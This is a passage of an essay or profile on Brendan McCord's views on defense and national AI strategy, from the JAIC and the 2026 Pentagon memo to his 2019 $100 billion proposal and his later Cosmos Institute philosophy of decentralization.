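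The January 2026 strategy is a six-page memo from the defense secretary, and two of McCord's three points are still easy to see in it. The Department of War (2026) wants "small, accountable teams" to put AI in the hands of troops and collect their feedback within days. It also set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including a competition to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, and an effort to bring AI agents into office work. These projects have to deliver something useful and also produce data, infrastructure and other building blocks for the rest of the department, as the JAIC planned for its National Mission Initiatives.

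The memo also has much of what was missing in 2018. Each project has a single leader, reports progress every month and had six months to give its first demonstration. The CDAO must be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Most of a system's future funding is supposed to depend on measures of how much people use it and how much it helps them. The memo still gives no budget for the individual projects.

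McCord's third point has fared much worse. The memo's section on "Responsible AI" concerns models with ideological "tuning" and companies' limits on how the military may use their products. Contracts for AI services must now allow "any lawful use". The department accepts that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and a new board can waive testing rules and other requirements that are not set by law.

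The memo does not mention or repeal the five principles of 2020. It does order the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new approach, and the principles are policy, not law. They may formally remain in effect, but a project leader who has to choose between more testing and a faster release now has clear instructions to favor speed.

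## What McCord has said since about government and defense AI

By August 2019, when McCord spoke to Smith for Eye on AI, he had moved on to two other jobs. He worked at Tulco, the billionaire Thomas Tull's investment company, which used machine learning to modernize businesses such as waste management and medical clothing. He was also a special government employee, an expert hired for a limited number of days, at the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress had created to recommend policy. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it with Robert Work, who had created Maven. McCord told Smith he found the commission encouraging because it was "getting brilliant people around the problem", but he did not describe his own work there.

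### The gaps outside defense

Smith asked whether the United States lacked the kind of national AI strategy that China, Russia and France had. McCord thought the military and intelligence agencies had made good progress but the country as a whole had not. He divided the national problem into military and intelligence effectiveness, economic competitiveness (including jobs lost to automation), and the future of democracy, which covered individual freedoms and the fairness of AI systems. He saw the largest gap in the economy and democracy, "not in the national security realm."

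One reason was that defense already had plenty of money. McCord called its resources "not meager" but "distributed badly in some cases". He thought some parts of the department kept their funding even though technological change had doomed them. He compared this to France in the 1960s, which subsidized coal and farming while the United States and the Soviet Union competed in space. The JAIC's budget supports his point, since it was a tiny part of the nearly $700 billion defense budget in 2019.

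His other example is weaker. He said that maybe 70% of the Air Force's budget went to "sustainment", but added that people would have to check the figure. He may have been thinking of a common rule of thumb that operating and supporting a weapon accounts for about 70% of its lifetime cost, which is a different measure.

McCord took a similar view of China. He was deeply concerned that its government used AI to tighten control at home and sold surveillance technology abroad, and he mentioned new reports that the Chinese company Huawei had helped with spying in Uganda. But he worried more about "what the U.S. is not doing". He thought recent American measures had "essentially done nothing to close the vacuum" between the two countries.

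He had seen some of this earlier that year while traveling through the Philippines and Thailand with investors and AI experts to advise the head of US Special Operations Command. Days before, bombers had attacked a church at Jolo in the southern Philippines. McCord recalled that the United States was giving the Philippines more than $100 million in development aid and a similar amount in military aid. China gave about $700,000 to families and publicized it skillfully on social media, while the Pentagon played down its part. McCord admired the Pentagon's restraint, but he thought it left people there unsure what to make of the United States. He also thought a single military unit could not see, let alone counter, a strategy China pursued through investment across a whole region.

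He also opposed turning away Chinese researchers. He called their departure after their doctorates "an immense loss" and said economic ties between the United States and China promoted stability. He acknowledged that China stole technology, and wanted companies to have a way to warn others when someone from the Chinese military applied for jobs under several names.

### The $100 billion proposal

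When Smith asked what a national effort would cost, McCord suggested "tens of billions, or a hundred billion dollars" over five years. He had reached the figure partly by adding up possible programs and partly by comparison with the Manhattan Project, which cost $2 billion at the time, or about $30 billion in 2019 money. Smith took up the higher number and asked how the government could spend it. McCord gave annual costs for eight programs:

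| Program | Cost per year | What the money would do |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | $1 billion | Pay $25,000 each, to triple the number of US citizens in computer science graduate programs |
| Worker training | Nearly $1 billion | Give companies a tax break for training staff in AI |
| Cloud credits | $1 billion | Give students $10,000 each to spend on computing |
| Test beds | About $100 million | Open shared sites for testing robots, drones and self-driving cars |
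| Data brokerage | $300 million | Pay universities to find, prepare and share useful data |
| New kinds of computer | Well over $1 billion | Develop quantum computers and neuromorphic ones, which imitate the brain |
| Safe and ethical AI | $400–500 million | Buy systems with these properties for government use |
| Wage support | About $1.5 billion | Expand the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages |

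These programs total a little over $6 billion a year, or about $32 billion over five years. That is within the "tens of billions" he first suggested but only about a third of $100 billion. McCord called the programs "just some examples", and he put no price on some of his larger ideas, such as applying AI to disaster relief. He also said a huge portion of the money would go to the workforce, so he may have had a bigger program in mind than his $1.5 billion figure for wage support implies. That amount is less than $10 per American worker per year, so it could make a difference only to a small group, such as people who had just lost their jobs to automation.

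Several of the programs let recipients choose how to use the money. A student with a cloud credit could decide what to compute and which company to buy from. McCord called this a "free-market" approach and said it would separate ideas from hardware constraints. Data brokerage was closer to the common foundation he had wanted at the Pentagon. Universities would collect and prepare data that many groups could use, a job he thought the government was badly equipped to do.

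The purchases of safe and ethical AI were meant to create a market. McCord pointed to clean energy, where governments had used their buying power to spread a technology, and suggested starting with fair lending systems, accountable facial recognition and aviation software. The proposal continued the ethics work in the defense strategy, but officials would have had to decide what counted as fair or accountable before they could buy anything. The Defense Innovation Board had taken more than a year to develop even general principles for one department.

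### His forecast

At the end of the interview, Smith asked whether the country would have a "robust, coordinated, well-funded national strategy" in five years (August 2024). McCord said, "I think there will be."

McCord had expected the NSCAI to keep mostly to national security, though he noted that Congress had left it room for other topics. The commissioners did address other topics in their final report, in March 2021. They asked Congress to double federal spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That is about as much in one year, for research alone, as McCord's eight programs would have cost in five. They also proposed a national research resource, to give academics the computing power and data that large companies had, and an academy to train technologists for government. Both proposals resemble ideas in the interview, but many people were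 proposing such things by then, so the resemblance is poor evidence of McCord's influence.

Congress did not follow the commission's schedule for research, but it created a White House office to coordinate federal work on AI, which opened in early 2021. In 2022 it also provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, which makes the hardware AI depends on, though chip factories were not among McCord's programs. The research resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, is the closest match to his cloud credits. A Hoover Institution biography of the policy adviser Dean Ball lists him as a co-chair of the pilot's steering committee and the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan. The White House published that plan in July 2025, eleven months after McCord's deadline, and the plan had no budget of its own.

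Later that year President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into an AI platform for science. In the order, Trump compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which McCord had used as a comparison for cost.

Help for workers has made the least progress. At an event in March 2026, Senator Mark Kelly discussed his own roadmap, which included money for the workforce and infrastructure. The moderator asked him which parts had a realistic chance, given how hard it was to win new federal spending (Brookings, 2026). McCord was right that AI would become a national priority, and by 2024 there was some coordination and a good deal of money for chips. But he was too optimistic about money for workers and students, who were at the center of his plan.

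Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up in recent years but remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies.

### Working with companies

McCord wanted the United States to find a new version of its Cold War partnership between government, business and universities, rather than copy how closely China's government, military and industry work together. He recalled that American business had often been at odds with the government before the Cold War, and that the partnership then worked for several decades. He admitted that nobody had found a new version. He said the government should attract companies with its purchasing power and with missions that matched their values, "not based on compelling businesses to do so".

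That line is hard to draw in practice. McCord noted that the government is the only customer for some products, and a company selling such a product may have little choice about the terms. Large AI companies have many other customers, but the government can still put pressure on them. At the end of February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on a long-term contract because they disagreed about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). McCord does not appear to have commented publicly on the dispute, and his general remarks from 2019 are too limited to show which side he would take.

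He again favored attraction as a response to China's surveillance exports. He suggested that the United States and its allies offer other countries a better product for free, as Google had done with Android, its operating system for phones. If the free system were good enough, rival systems without off switches or ethical safeguards would lose much of their value. He was especially keen on federated learning, which lets hospitals, for example, train a shared model without handing over their patients' records. He also wanted the United States to help build a global disaster response system, which he thought would promote American values better than competing over surveillance.

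Guyer (2022), in *The West Is Testing Out a Lot of Shiny New Military Tech*, quoted McCord, by then a hedge-fund manager, calling the war in Ukraine the first broadband war. McCord explained that armies had fought with networks before, but over connections that carried little data. Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite internet service, let Ukrainian forces send high-quality video, which he called an "incredible advantage".

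He added that Ukraine seemed "half a generation ahead" in working the technology it had into new ways of fighting. This fits the 2018 strategy's emphasis on experiments by troops in the field. He was giving his impression as an outside observer in the first year of the war, and he offered no measure of how far ahead Ukraine was. CNAS lists one more item on the subject under his name, an undated discussion of commercial and military AI with Paul Scharre and Gregory Allen.

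### From defense to philosophy

McCord has said little about defense since he founded the Cosmos Institute. The Pentagon usually comes up as part of his life story. In May 2025, Gentry introduced him as a submariner who had reached "the front lines of defense innovation", sold two companies for more than $400 million, and then moved on to philosophy. Joe Lonsdale, the host of *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?*, also begins with the submarines and the strategy, then turns to what McCord sees as the mistaken approaches of doomsayers, accelerationists, regulators and techno-authoritarians. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, which builds the Maven software, but his summary of the episode lists no discussion of military AI.

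McCord keeps some ties to the industry. Brookings lists him on the advisory boards of SAP National Security Services and Applied Intuition, which both sell software to the military.

In *How can we develop AI that helps, rather than harms, people?*, McCord says the choice is to "build for freedom or watch as others build for control", and cites Soviet bureaucracy and Chinese surveillance as warnings. His concern about surveillance goes back to 2019, but his main worry now is people who let an AI system make their decisions for them, which he discussed in an Oxford interview, *From Philosophy to Code* (McCord and Green, 2025). He argued that a free society depends on people who can direct their own lives, and that this ability weakens without practice. If people do not develop their own moral judgment, he said, they end up either exploiting one another or living under a bureaucracy that has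 to tell everyone what to do.

He also thought AI called for a new degree for people who go into government, combining engineering with the humanities. He told Green that Oxford once trained Britain's leaders in Greek and Roman classics, then added a degree in philosophy, politics and economics after the First World War because the state had become more complex. He had wanted many more computer scientists in 2019, and now he wanted them and future officials to think about what the technology was for.

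McCord has been more direct about regulation. In written answers to readers that the Cosmos Institute published in 2026, he called the European Union's AI Act "a classic example of doctor-induced illness". He said only the largest companies could afford to comply with it and that it did "essentially nothing" about the risks. He gave no evidence for either claim, and the second was premature because most of the act's rules for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect. He preferred to ask what people should build, fund and teach. This fits his 2019 idea of using government purchases to spread safe AI, but he now hoped much of the work would stay outside electoral politics for as long as possible.

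He said he would trust much more capable AI only as far as people could correct and challenge it, within institutions that kept human judgment in place. People had to be able to "question, revise, and refuse the system's guidance when it matters most". He did not apply this standard to weapons, but it goes further than the off switch in the Pentagon's principles, because an officer who can shut a system down may still lack the time or grounds to question its advice.

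### One structure or many

In 2019 Smith asked McCord whether a central authority should allocate the $100 billion, and McCord said yes. He thought the money would be "best managed in one structure", and that an existing agency would need several hundred or even thousands more people to do it. Other agencies would then spend the money. A few minutes earlier he had proposed something looser, an "American AI Institute" where officials would work with academics, businesses and philanthropists. He did not explain how the institute and the central authority would fit together.

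Since then he has made decentralization one of the Cosmos Institute's three principles. He often cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can gather all the knowledge scattered across a society. In 2026 he also said that China's AI strategy was coherent but "brittle", because it left too little room to discover and correct mistakes. He had earlier given coherence as the reason for putting the American money in one structure.

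The two positions seem compatible. McCord wanted central management of a public budget, which is much more limited than central control of what people do with AI. Students, companies and universities would have made many of the decisions. At the Pentagon, too, he wanted independent projects built on a shared foundation. In 2025 he still praised MIT's Radiation Laboratory, a federally funded wartime radar project, for meeting the needs of its time.

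The Cosmos Institute has also argued that some problems need a higher authority. Its essay *When Decentralization Fails* describes farmers near Valencia who have shared water for centuries. Local associations divide the water, and a tribunal above them settles disputes. For AI, the essay leaves most decisions to bodies such as medical associations, but it accepts that protecting the most powerful models from theft requires government coordination. It adds that procurement officers can refuse to buy systems that fall short of professional standards.

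But someone in McCord's single structure would still have had to decide how much to spend on quantum computers and how much on retraining workers. Nobody knew in 2019 which would matter more, and a central office has no special way of finding out. This is Hayek's objection, and letting students choose their own cloud provider does not answer it. Mistakes also spread further when one office controls the whole budget than when several agencies have their own. McCord now values decentralization partly because it keeps "mistakes from becoming total".

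McCord has probably changed his mind somewhat. He told Green in October 2025 that he had discovered philosophy only four years earlier, about two years after his interview with Smith. He was also asked different questions, since Smith asked how to spend federal money and later interviewers mostly asked how people should live with AI. He still favors many projects on a shared foundation, but he now looks to philanthropists and entrepreneurs for much of the leadership he once expected from Washington. He wrote in 2026 that he would have to take it seriously if someone showed him that decentralization produced worse results in a field he cared about, but he has not said whether defense might be such a field.
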